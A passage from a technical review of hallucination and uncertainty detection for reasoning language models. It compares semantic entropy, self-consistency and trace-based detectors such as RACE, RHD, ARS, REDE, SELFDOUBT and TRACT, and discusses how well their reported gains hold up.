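Uncertainty fell from the first half of the text to the second in every group, as if the model became more confident in whatever it had already written. In the second half, the Type I outputs had lower uncertainty than their correct controls. The drop between halves is about as large as the difference between wrong and correct outputs, so a score averaged over the whole text mixes the two effects.

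### The same questions with and without reasoning

A better way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to give a model the same questions with and without it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) did this with four models, one of them a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It tested each model with three prompts for step-by-step reasoning, four datasets, eight detectors and two rules for labelling answers, for a total of 768 settings. The detector's AUROC was lower with reasoning in 440 of them, or 57%.

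That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because random variation would lower the AUROC in about half the settings even if reasoning had no effect. The result also depends on how answers are labelled. In Cheng and colleagues' breakdown for seven of the detectors, the AUROC fell in 66% of settings when they labelled answers by matching words, but in only 53% when they compared meanings. *The Illusion of Progress* found rules like word matching unreliable, particularly for long answers.

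The pilot experiment is more convincing because it used multiple-choice questions, where the label is whether the model chose the right option. The detector was the probability of the chosen option. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, reasoning raised the distilled model's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4% and cut the entropy of its option probabilities by 87%, but the detector's AUROC fell from 71.8% to 64.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model without special training for reasoning, AUROC fell from 80.0% to 76.1%. It also fell for both models on the other two question sets.

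The tablet problem shows why this could happen. Without a trace, the model has to give a price directly, and any doubt about the length of February can lower the probability of that price. Once the trace contains "19 tablets at €3 each", the answer "€57" is almost certain. Its probability no longer reflects the doubt, which affected an earlier token.

Reasoning also corrected many of the models' mistakes, so the AUROCs with and without reasoning are measured on different sets of errors. The mistakes that remained may always have been the hardest to detect, which could explain some of the fall.

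Cheng and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that consistency-based methods are more robust than those that use internal states or the model's own judgement. Out of 96 settings for each detector, the AUROC fell in 68 for SelfCheckGPT's prompting version, 64 for perplexity, 56 for SelfCheckGPT's entailment version and 48 for Eigenscore. It fell least often, in 41, for LLM-Check's attention score, an internal method, but that score was often close to chance to begin with and so had little room to fall.

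One of their examples shows how repeated sampling can help. When the prompt asked a model to identify Walter Matthau's first film by dividing the problem into parts, the model gave a wrong answer and cited IMDb and Wikipedia in support. The certainty it reported rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But the correct answer, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of 15 samples for Eigenscore and 1 of 20 for SelfCheckGPT, so there was at least some disagreement to detect.

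Consistency checking was less robust on the distilled reasoning model. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's entailment version fell from 71.3% without reasoning to 54.1% with it using word-matching labels, and from 60.2% to 53.4% using labels that compare meanings. Perplexity's AUROC rose from 51.6% to 65.9% with the meaning-based labels. However, the scores without reasoning are an awkward baseline, because Cheng and colleagues obtained them by forcing the model to begin with an empty reasoning block. This is an unusual way to run a reasoning model, and the model's accuracy was well below normal.

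### Other tests on reasoning models

The older methods do better in more recent tests, which use models that reason at greater length. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tests two black-box signals on three open reasoning models, allowing up to 60,000 tokens per response. One is self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer. It uses the same idea as semantic entropy but needs only the final answers. In the tablet example, six of the ten samples gave "20", so the self-consistency is 0.6.

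The other signal was verbalized confidence, a percentage that the model reports alongside its answer. With several samples, Del and colleagues averaged this percentage over those that gave the most common answer. They also tried the plain average of the two signals. The AUROCs over 17 tasks were:

| Tasks | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Verbalized confidence, 1 sample | Verbalized confidence, 8 samples | Both signals, 2 samples |
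|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | 79.4% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Other STEM (8) | 75.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| Humanities (6) | 71.3% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 74.9% |

None of these scores is near chance, and the combination with two samples beat either signal with eight. The averages don't show the large differences between subjects. With eight samples, self-consistency scored 66.8% on law and 90.0% on mathematics competition problems, though there were only 60 of those problems. Verbalized confidence scored 59.4% on law.

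Del and colleagues also found evidence that long reasoning makes self-consistency a weaker signal. They ran gpt-oss-20b with short and with extended reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens equal. After extended reasoning, self-consistency was markedly worse at separating right from wrong answers in mathematics, physics and psychology, while verbalized confidence remained strong. This may be because the model tries out several answers within a long trace and discards most of them, settling some of the disagreement that would have appeared between short samples.

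Self-consistency can be a better signal than verbalized confidence. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), it beat both verbalized confidence and perplexity for two language models on every dataset in the comparison.

Semantic entropy itself also worked on reasoning models. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested it with ten samples on seven of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. Its average AUROC was 74.1%, compared with 74.5% for verbalized confidence and 69.6% for trace length. This is close to the 73% and 77% that semantic entropy scored on short answers in *The Illusion of Progress*, although the questions and models were different.

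Pandey and colleagues were comparing semantic entropy with their own new detector, so they had no incentive to overstate semantic entropy's performance. They also measured the accuracy of the answers that remain when a user discards the most doubtful ones, and the two detectors performed equally well. Two other sampling methods, which measure how far responses spread out as vectors, had average AUROCs of only 65.1% and 63.6%. Repeated sampling is therefore not enough without a good way to compare the responses.

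Most questions in these two tests were multiple-choice, and the labels cover only the final answer. A detector can therefore score well by predicting which answers are wrong, without recognising bad reasoning. Zollicoffer and Vu (2026) argue in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* that even detectors that process the whole trace may rely on cues from its ending.

### Which assumptions carry over

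Semantic entropy depends on being able to tell whether two responses mean the same thing. This is still easy for final answers, especially multiple-choice ones, but comparing whole traces is as unreliable as comparing long answers.

Dividing the trace into claims avoids that problem but requires many more responses. A Type I trace has about 53 claims, so with three questions per claim and ten samples per question, checking one trace would take about 1,590 short responses. The method also needs claims that make sense on their own. "RFC 3866 concerns language tags" is easy to turn into a question, but "that leaves 9 days" can't be understood without the rest of the tablet problem. The 85.2% on RFCs may therefore not extend to mathematics, where many claims are intermediate results.

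Another assumption is that wrong answers vary between samples. The independent tests show that they often do, even after long reasoning. As with short answers, the exception is a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

The assumption that errors have low probabilities fares worse. A long trace makes the final answer look certain, and it also makes earlier doubt harder to detect, because one improbable token hardly changes an average over 1,400 tokens. The probabilities are also often unavailable. Pandey and colleagues point out that commercial providers do not release them for reasoning tokens, and the three commercial models they tested gave only summaries of their traces.

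Checking facts against outside sources should still work on long traces, because a trace's length doesn't affect a source's accuracy. A single search of the RFC index would have shown that the title given for RFC 3866 was false. But Lu and colleagues chose only detectors that need no external knowledge base, and Cheng and colleagues left out both retrieval and trained probes such as SAPLMA. Their results therefore don't show how well a probe would do on reasoning traces, whether or not it was trained on them.

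## Do detectors built for reasoning traces do better?

Detectors built for reasoning traces do better in the papers that introduce them, although weak baselines account for part of the gain. An ordinary probe already works fairly well on reasoning models. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token of each answer had AUROCs of 67% to 87% on four datasets. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, a similar probe scored 78% to 83% on the same model. These papers' own methods, ARS and REDE, mostly add another 4 to 12 points.

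Of the three other designs, RACE compares several traces, RHD compares predictions from different layers, and SELFDOUBT looks for expressions of doubt. All five discard or ignore much of the trace, but they differ in which parts they use.

### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Repeated samples may reach the same answer by different reasoning. In the tablet problem, one sample might reach €57 by using a 28-day February and another by subtracting 20 from 29. Semantic entropy over the answers is then zero, although the two traces contradict each other. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents RACE, which is designed to use such contradictions.

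RACE takes the model's main response and five further samples. A separate 8-billion-parameter model, the extractor, condenses each trace to the few steps needed to reach its answer, usually in 85 to 100 tokens. RACE then adds up four scores:

- The first is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the other condensed traces contradict each step of the main one. Steps that matter more to the answer count for more.
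- The second is the spread of the sampled answers. It comes from SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that gives less weight to loosely matched clusters.
- The third is how unpredictable the extractor finds the sampled answers after reading the condensed main trace.
- The fourth is the share of named entities in the full trace that are missing from its condensed version. If the full trace names ten people and places and the condensed one keeps six, this score is 0.4.

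The extractor also supplies the attention weights and token probabilities, so RACE needs only text from the model under test. The extractor acts as a proxy model here, so its probabilities are not those of the model under test.

Wang and colleagues motivate the sum with an identity for the joint entropy of the reasoning R and the answer A, given the question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q).

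The last term, the mutual information I, measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. RACE's third score stands in for −I, but it estimates H(A | R, Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the reasoning is known. Since −I equals H(A | R, Q) − H(A | Q), the four-part sum counts H(A | Q), the uncertainty about the answer before the reasoning is known, one more time than the joint entropy does. The identity explains why these quantities are relevant, but it doesn't justify adding them with equal weights.

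Wang and colleagues tested the sum on six reasoning models, from distilled models with 7 billion parameters to the full DeepSeek-R1, using four sets of factual questions. RACE's AUROCs ranged from 72% to 91%, and it beat the best existing method in 23 of the 24 pairings of model and question set, by 0.7 to 6.3 points. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, where semantic entropy scored 80.3% and RACE 77.4%.

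Condensing the traces was essential. When Wang and colleagues compared the raw traces paragraph by paragraph, the AUROC was only 49% to 71%. Adding that comparison to SINdex worsened its results in 18 of 24 pairings.

The score for contradictions between traces contributed the most of the four. Leaving it out lowered performance by two to three points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Leaving out the score for missing entities lowered performance by less than half a point. For one model, the contradiction score alone did slightly better than all four together.

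These tests covered fairly short traces. Wang and colleagues stopped each main response at 2,048 tokens and discarded it if the reasoning had not ended by then. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Qwen3-8B's traces averaged 2,294 tokens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 5,606 on mathematics. Wang and colleagues' limit would cut off many of those traces.

RACE took 49% longer than generating one response. That figure depends on generating all six responses in parallel on one processor. A user who pays by the token would pay for about six responses.

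### Predictions that change between layers

Sun and colleagues look for signs of error in the computation. Like the TriLens detector, they read a prediction for the next token from each of several late layers. Their Reasoning Score measures how far these predictions differ from the final one:

Reasoning Score of a step = average of JSD(q_N, q_j) over its tokens and over the chosen layers j.

Here q_j is the set of token probabilities at layer j, q_N is the set at the final layer, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Suppose the final layer gives "28" a probability of 0.9 and "29" a probability of 0.1. A late layer that gives each token 0.5 contributes 0.10 nats.

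Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low one as shallow pattern-matching. To test this, they added an irrelevant remark to each of 300 school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o identify the steps where the remark had misled the reasoning. Those steps had significantly lower scores. The result fits the interpretation, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. A low score might also mean that a step was easy, since a step like "March: 10 days" shouldn't need much late computation.

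Sun and colleagues' detector, RHD, looks for three patterns they found in hallucinated traces. The Reasoning Score fluctuates more in the early steps. Later steps attend more to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. Among steps with very high scores, the score rises with perplexity. They call these very high-scoring steps "overthinking" because they often replace a correct result with a wrong one. For example, a trace might correctly count ten days in February and then change the count to nine. RHD is a weighted sum of the average score and a measure of each pattern.

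The test data came from two distilled DeepSeek models. A trace counted as hallucinated only if, from some step onwards, more than 90% of 16 fresh continuations ended in a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues also removed plainly illogical traces and kept errors that human readers failed to find within three to eight minutes. These filters match their definition of a persuasive error but exclude mistakes that a careful reader would notice quickly.

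With the 7-billion-parameter model, RHD had AUROCs of 79.8% on mathematics, 65.3% on science and 73.6% on questions combining several facts. GPT-4o did better on science, reaching 70.5% just by reading the trace. The mathematics set had only 57 questions, with one hallucinated and one truthful trace for each. An AUROC from so few traces has a standard error of about four points, nearly as large as RHD's lead over the next-best method.

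The detector may also depend less on the Reasoning Score than the score's name suggests. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* reimplemented RHD with what it describes as the original weights, and the weight on the average Reasoning Score is zero. For question answering, the only term with a nonzero weight is the attention to earlier unusual steps.

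### Disturbing the model at the end of its trace

*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (ARS) starts from an experiment with Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA. It compared activations at every layer for the same answers with and without the preceding trace. Including the trace had mixed effects on detection and sometimes made it worse. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, but the result agrees with Cheng and colleagues' broader finding that reasoning can obscure the signs of error. The ARS paper's explanation is that a probe may learn the wording of the trace instead of signs that the answer is wrong.

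ARS therefore looks for answers that change easily. At the last token of the trace, it adds random noise to the activations in the next-to-last layer and lets the model write an answer. It does this six times for each training question, and the model itself judges which of the new answers agree with the original. ARS then trains a small linear map on the answers' activations, with the loss

L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))].

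Here s⁺ is the similarity between the original answer and one that agrees with it, and each s⁻ is the similarity between the original answer and one that disagrees. Minimising L brings agreeing answers together and pushes disagreeing ones away. The temperature τ sets how much weight the most similar disagreeing answers get. At test time, the method adds no noise and does no repeated sampling, and an existing detector takes the mapped activations as input.

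The assumption is that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. The paper proves that a probe on the mapped activations has an error of at most C(1 − η) + e, where η is how often the map places an agreeing answer closer than a disagreeing one, C is a constant, and e is the lowest error possible from stability alone. Training can increase η but can't reduce e. If the tablet trace already reads "19 tablets at €3 each", a small disturbance is unlikely to change the wrong answer, €57, which may be as stable as €60 would be after a correct trace.

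The paper reports, as evidence that e is small, that stability alone correctly classified 80.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were correct. If the model solved 81% of the problems, accepting every answer would do just as well.

With Qwen3-8B, the map raised a supervised probe's AUROC by 5 points on each of two factual datasets and by 11 and 12 points on two mathematical ones. The gains were larger for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe designed to work without labels, whose AUROC rose from 66.9% to 86.6% on TruthfulQA. But according to the paper, CCS's AUROC was calculated over pairs of difference vectors, so it may not be comparable with AUROCs for single answers.

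The gains also depend heavily on tuning. These are the AUROCs on TruthfulQA at different temperatures:

| Temperature τ | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 83.7% |
| 1.0 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| 2.0 | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| 3.0 | 54.3% | 79.0% |
| Without ARS | 66.9% | 78.7% |

ARS made the supervised probe worse at most temperatures. The main results use the best temperature for each detector, and no single temperature gives both detectors a clear gain. The improvement recurred on a second random split of the data, so it's probably not luck, but a new user would need labelled examples to find the right settings.

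The claim that ARS transfers between datasets needs a similar qualification. A map learned on school mathematics gave an AUROC of 87.8% on TriviaQA, but a probe with no map scored 86.6% there.

### Removing most of the steps

REDE, the method in *Reasoning Denoiser*, edits the trace before it goes to a detector. Most of the unneeded steps the paper found in Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition problems repeated something that a later step said more completely. These repetitive steps were about twice as common as irrelevant ones. The model's confidence didn't separate unneeded steps from informative ones, but its attention did. On average, the last token of the answer gave informative steps about three times as much attention as irrelevant ones and twice as much as repetitive ones.

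REDE uses this attention as a training signal, treating the steps that receive the most attention in each training trace as informative and those that receive the least as noisy. A small network then learns to move informative steps close together and scatter noisy ones. At test time, REDE measures how far each step lies from its neighbours in the same trace and removes the most isolated steps. Removing 70% of the steps worked best in one test, close to the share of unneeded steps in the competition solutions.

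Filtering raised a supervised probe's AUROC by 4 to 9 points across two models and four datasets, and perplexity's by 3 to 15. The paper's ablations on TruthfulQA show which parts of the method matter:

| Steps given to the detector | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Random selection | 63.2% | 74.6% |
| Selected by a language model | 70.1% | 74.8% |
| Selected by attention alone | 80.5% | 85.0% |
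| Best existing pruning method for each detector | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Selected by REDE | 87.3% | 86.4% |

Random selection lowers the scores, so a shorter trace isn't better in itself. The trained network improves on attention alone by only 1.5 points for the supervised probe, but by more for CCS. The part of the network's training that scatters noisy steps matters most. Without it, the probe fell to 80.1%, slightly below its score on the full trace.

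*Reasoning Denoiser* concludes that existing pruning methods, which were designed to shorten reasoning, don't consistently improve detection. But two of the four methods it tested improved all four detectors, and one of them did slightly better than REDE with the supervised probe. The evidence for removing steps is therefore stronger than the evidence for using REDE to do it.

REDE normally needs the activations of the model that wrote the trace. A variant for closed models passes the text through a proxy model and uses the proxy's activations. Those activations can show which steps the proxy treats as relevant to the answer, but not which steps influenced the original model.

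### Doubts and checks

SELFDOUBT, the detector that Pandey and colleagues compared with semantic entropy, needs only the text of one trace. It weighs expressions of doubt against explicit checks. A tablet trace with "maybe February has 28 days" and no further discussion would look risky. A later check of whether 2024 was a leap year would offset the doubt.

Traces with no hedging led to correct answers 96% of the time. Pandey and colleagues therefore accept those answers immediately and apply the full score to the rest. The combination accepted 71% of the answers, and 90% of those were right. The remaining 29% would need another check. This is a large improvement for a model that is right 70% of the time on its own, but a small one for a model that is right 88% of the time.

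SELFDOUBT takes about a tenth as much computation as semantic entropy with ten samples, but it can miss mistakes stated without hedging. The false-premise trace in the tablet problem contains no hedge, so SELFDOUBT would immediately accept its wrong answer. The signal may also be less reliable for commercial models, because a summary of the reasoning can leave out both hedges and checks.

### What counts as noise

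The five designs would treat the same correction differently. In the corrected tablet trace, step 2 leaves out 20 February and step 4 begins "Wait, the 20th counts too". REDE is likely to remove step 2 because a later step replaces it, and RACE's extractor would probably drop it too. SELFDOUBT would use the "Wait" and the recount after it as its evidence. For RHD, a sudden rise in the Reasoning Score at step 4 could mean either useful checking or overthinking. ARS examines the step only as part of the context for the answer.

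| Detector | Signal | Noise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Contradictions between condensed traces, and varied answers | Exploration and repetition | Text of several responses |
| RHD | Changes in late-layer predictions, and attention to unusual steps | Wording of the trace | Activations, attention and probabilities |
| ARS | An answer that changes under a small disturbance | Variation in the trace that leaves the answer unchanged | Activations |
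| REDE | Steps that receive attention from the answer | Irrelevant and repetitive steps | Activations, and attention during training |
| SELFDOUBT | Doubts that no check offsets | The rest of the trace | Text of one trace |

Discarding abandoned steps makes sense for predicting whether the final answer is wrong, but it is a poor choice for finding every false claim, since those steps may contain many of them.

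### How well the gains hold up

Some of these detectors also appear as baselines in later papers, and their scores vary widely. The table gives AUROCs for the same detector, model and dataset:

| Detector | Model and dataset | Wang and colleagues | ARS paper | REDE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TriviaQA | 81.8% | 49.9% | – |
| RACE | Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | – | 67.6% | 80.8% |
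| ARS with CCS | Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | – | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| ARS with CCS | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | – | 80.9% | 75.4% |
| RHD | Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | – | 56.1% | 58.1% |
| Semantic entropy | Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | – | 65.6% | 54.4% |
| Supervised probe | Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | – | 78.7% | 80.4% |

RACE's drop from 81.8% to 49.9% may reflect a problem with the second experiment rather than a failure to replicate. Nearly every other method also performed at chance on that model and dataset, including a supervised probe trained on thousands of examples. The same probe scored at least 69% on the model's other three datasets. A fault in the data or the activations seems more likely than so many methods failing at once.

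Another baseline in the ARS paper is suspicious, so a new method's lead over it is weak evidence that the method is better. Qwen3-8B's verbalized confidence in its answers had an AUROC of 23.9% on difficult mathematics problems. Reversing the scale would give 76.1%, close to what Del and colleagues found for verbalized confidence.

RHD's low scores are harder to assess. The ARS paper used its own version of RHD because no public code was available, and both later tests used different models and data from the original. The tests do show that RHD's success on persuasive errors doesn't automatically extend to ordinary wrong answers. The ARS and REDE papers share a senior author, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

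The gains for ARS, REDE and RHD were measured only on open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and RHD's main tests used models with at most 14 billion. These detectors need access to activations, so they can't be tested directly on commercial models. RACE was tested on the full DeepSeek-R1, where its lead over the best existing method was less than two points on three of the four datasets. Only SELFDOUBT was tested on commercial models.

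Almost all the evidence also concerns wrong answers. RACE, ARS, REDE and SELFDOUBT were scored only against whether the final answer was correct. Sun and colleagues labelled whole traces, but counted a trace as hallucinated only if it reliably led to a wrong answer. This matters most for RACE, which Wang and colleagues say can detect hallucinations even when the answer appears correct. Their labels, however, count it as a false alarm when RACE flags bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

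## Do detectors judge the reasoning or only the final answer?

Some detectors respond only to the final answer. Others use the reasoning, but they seem to respond to its style, length or agreement with other traces rather than to whether each step follows from the ones before it. Both types can still predict which answers are wrong.

Zollicoffer and Vu devised two tests to find which detectors depend on endpoint cues, meaning signals from the final answer or its wording rather than from the reasoning before it.

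### Two edits to one trace

FORCE replaces the final answer in every sampled trace with the true answer and leaves the reasoning alone. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. The table applies both to an invented trace for the tablet problem, where the right answer is €60:

| Step | Original | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February has 28 days | February has 28 days | February has 28 days |
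| 2 | 9 days in February, 10 in March | 9 days in February, 10 in March | 9 days in February, 10 in March |
| 3 | 19 days in all | 19 days in all | 19 days in all |
| 4 | 19 × €3 = €57 | 19 × €3 = €57 | 19 × €3 = €57 |
| 5 | Final answer: €57 | Final answer: €60 | – |

All three versions keep the label "wrong" because the label depends on the answer the model originally gave. The false premise remains after both edits, so a detector that judges the reasoning should still give the trace a high score. A detector that uses only the answer can't distinguish the FORCE version from a correct trace.

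A detector could do well on either the FORCE or the REMOVE test without noticing the mistake about February. FORCE puts €60 right after a calculation that comes to €57, a contradiction that rarely occurs in traces with correct answers. REMOVE still leaves €57 in step 4.

Zollicoffer and Vu ran the tests on five models and four benchmarks. One benchmark asks who holds which object after a series of swaps. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and CausalT5K contains causal claims set in misleading stories. For each question, the model wrote ten traces of up to 2,048 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.3, a low setting that makes the traces more alike.

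They compared eight scorers, including their own, TRACT. Averaging their AUROCs over the 20 pairings of model and benchmark gives:

| Scorer | FORCE | REMOVE | Average gap between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identical answers | 50.0% | 51.1% | 3.8 points |
| Semantic entropy | 50.0% | 53.6% | 7.6 points |
| Contradiction between responses | 54.6% | 54.8% | 3.2 points |
| Text similarity (BSC) | 57.2% | 56.3% | 3.6 points |
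| Text similarity (NCS) | 56.7% | 56.9% | 3.5 points |
| Text similarity (SEU) | 52.6% | 57.4% | 10.2 points |
| RACE | 53.1% | 59.7% | 11.8 points |
| TRACT | 67.2% | 68.0% | 1.3 points |

RACE, which scores the consistency of both answers and condensed traces, changed the most. With Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC on object tracking was 76.2% under FORCE and 54.7% under REMOVE. On GPQA Diamond, with the same model, it was 24.3% under FORCE and 59.0% under REMOVE. An AUROC of 24.3% means that RACE usually gave a case whose original answer was correct a higher risk score than one whose original answer was wrong.

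RACE's design may explain this, but the explanation is untested. According to Wang and colleagues, the extractor that condenses each trace takes the predicted answer as an input. If FORCE supplies €60 as that answer, the extractor has to look for steps leading to a figure the trace never reached.

Small language models also tend to follow a stated answer rather than the working. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions and gave them to models with the questions. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with an answer line, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. When correct working ended in a wrong answer line, 7-billion-parameter models scored at or near zero. A 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

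RACE's extractor is close in size to the models where Garcia found a strong effect, but Garcia's models were answering questions, not condensing traces. Language models that grade other models' work can have a similar weakness, ignoring faulty steps and looking only at the result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as "fallacy oversight."

### What a score of 50% means

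Semantic entropy and the share of identical answers both had an AUROC of exactly 50% under FORCE in all 20 pairings. Any scorer that compares only the answers will have this AUROC once all ten answers to each question agree, because every question then gets the same score and every wrong case ties with every correct one.

The result shows what these scorers measure, but they can still help predict wrong answers. FORCE removes the disagreement that they measure, whereas in ordinary use that disagreement is evidence that an answer may be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve of its settings, although no correlation exceeded 0.6.

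The REMOVE results are harder to interpret. On MATH-500, semantic entropy's score rose from 50% under FORCE to 77.4% under REMOVE with GPT-OSS-120B, and to 79.7% with Nemotron-30B. Zollicoffer and Vu interpret such shifts as a sign that a detector responds to how, or whether, the answer appears. But a detector that needed the answer to be announced should do badly under REMOVE, and semantic entropy did better.

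A more likely explanation is that the result still appears in the working, as €57 does in step 4 of the tablet trace. This fits the results on GPQA Diamond, where semantic entropy stayed within one percentage point of 50% for every model. Its questions are multiple-choice, so the working may never mention the chosen letter.

A detector can score similarly on both tests and still perform poorly. The score for contradictions between responses changed by less than four points in every pairing outside CausalT5K, but on GPQA Diamond it was between 46% and 57% for four models and about 33% for the fifth.

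### What TRACT measures

TRACT deletes announcement steps before it computes anything, which removes the most obvious endpoint cues. It then measures hedging, step length and shared vocabulary in the remaining text. For hedging, it counts words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "however" in each step and fits a straight line to see whether hedging rises or falls over the trace. It also tracks how step length changes.

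To compare vocabulary, TRACT takes every pair of traces and computes the Jaccard distance,

distance = 1 − (words in both traces) / (words in either trace).

If one trace contained only "19 tablets cost €57" and another only "20 tablets cost €60", they would share two of six distinct words, so the distance between them would be 0.67. TRACT averages each measurement over the ten traces or their 45 pairs, then combines the averages into one score for the question.

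TRACT had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 pairings under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. REMOVE is the fairer comparison because FORCE disables the scorers that compare answers. TRACT did badly on object tracking with two models, scoring 53.6% with GPT-OSS-120B and 44.6% with Nova Pro. Nova Pro's traces may be unusual, because all eight scorers were below 50% on them under REMOVE.

FORCE and REMOVE edit the announcement, which TRACT discards, so TRACT's scores should hardly change under these tests. Their stability is therefore not evidence that TRACT judges reasoning well.

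TRACT does not check any inference either. Changing "February has 29 days" to "February has 28 days" in a correct trace would leave the hedging and step lengths the same and alter only one number in the vocabulary. TRACT may also depend indirectly on the answer. Its vocabulary features alone reached 80.3% on MATH-500, where the last steps of the working often state the result. Traces that reach the same result would therefore still share that result in their vocabulary after TRACT had deleted the final answer announcement.

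Other work suggests that style is a weak guide to correctness. *CoRA* (2026) tried to predict whether answers were correct from the surface wording of traces. On medical and science questions, many AUROCs were between 50% and 60%. They were higher on mathematics, at 59.2% for one model and 74.1% for a version that *CoRA* trained to align its reasoning with its confidence.

Hedging has the same limits. Pandey and colleagues found that the absence of hedging in a trace was a good sign, but this does not seem to hold for answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 56%. After controlling for trace length, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found denser hedging in wrong traces in one set of tasks but no significant difference in another.

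### Combining TRACT with other detectors

Zollicoffer and Vu also trained a simple classifier to combine TRACT with each of the other scorers, using unedited traces. They report average gains over TRACT alone of 5.4 to 20.0 points. However, the reported averages use the best partner for each benchmark, chosen after the results were known. The last column uses the share of identical answers as the partner throughout:

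| Model | TRACT alone | Best partner for each benchmark | Share of identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.6% | 80.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 84.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.6% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Nemotron-30B | 78.4% | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Nova Pro | 59.1% | 79.1% | 79.1% |

The average AUROC rose for every model, even with a fixed partner. The most consistently helpful partners were the share of identical answers and semantic entropy, the two scorers that FORCE had reduced to chance performance. The gains are measured against TRACT alone, so they are better evidence that answer agreement helps than that TRACT does.

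In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied the repeated mistakes that answer agreement misses. They use the term "committed failure" for cases where the model settles on a wrong approach early in its trace. They deleted everything after the answer marker, then looked for signs of this failure in the token probabilities of a single trace.

In committed failures, the probabilities in an early part of the trace predicted a wrong answer better than those in the whole trace, so the signal can't come only from the ending. But Thoria and colleagues picked the most predictive of several prefix lengths, which makes it easier to find a stronger early signal by chance.

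### A stricter test

Testing whether detectors judge reasoning requires labels for the reasoning. Flagging bad reasoning behind a correct answer counts against a detector under Zollicoffer and Vu's labels, as it does under those in the original tests of RACE.

The test should also change one inference while keeping the answer, length and style the same. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) did part of this for process reward models by having a language model insert a plausible error into the middle of correct solutions. In a manual check of 200 of these, 98% kept the original style. But the errors also made the final answers wrong, so a detector could still pass by checking only the answer. Errors that cancel out, as in the tablet trace with the extra tablet, would prevent this by leaving the final answer correct.

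The opposite test, which changes the style but keeps the reasoning valid, is just as useful. Shihab and colleagues added redundant restatements, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and inserted words such as "clearly". If the score changes, the detector is responding to something other than correctness.

Length must be controlled for separately, because wrong traces tend to be longer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. *U-Space* also padded traces without changing their answers, so any consistent change in a detector's score had to come from the padding.

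Finally, the test should compare traces of the same question. When AUROC is pooled over many questions, a detector can score well by recognising hard questions, even if it can't tell a good trace from a bad one. TRACT gives all ten traces of a question a single score, so its AUROC within a question would be 50% by definition.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling right answers from wrong ones, using five reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks. Confidence scores based on token probabilities or the model's own ratings often had an AUROC near 50%, which is chance level. The paper's own method cuts a trace three-quarters of the way through, has the model finish it again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. This method had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 model-benchmark pairings, typically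 around 70%. On olympiad science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reached the same answer again 66.0% of the time when its original answer was right and 22.3% when it was wrong.

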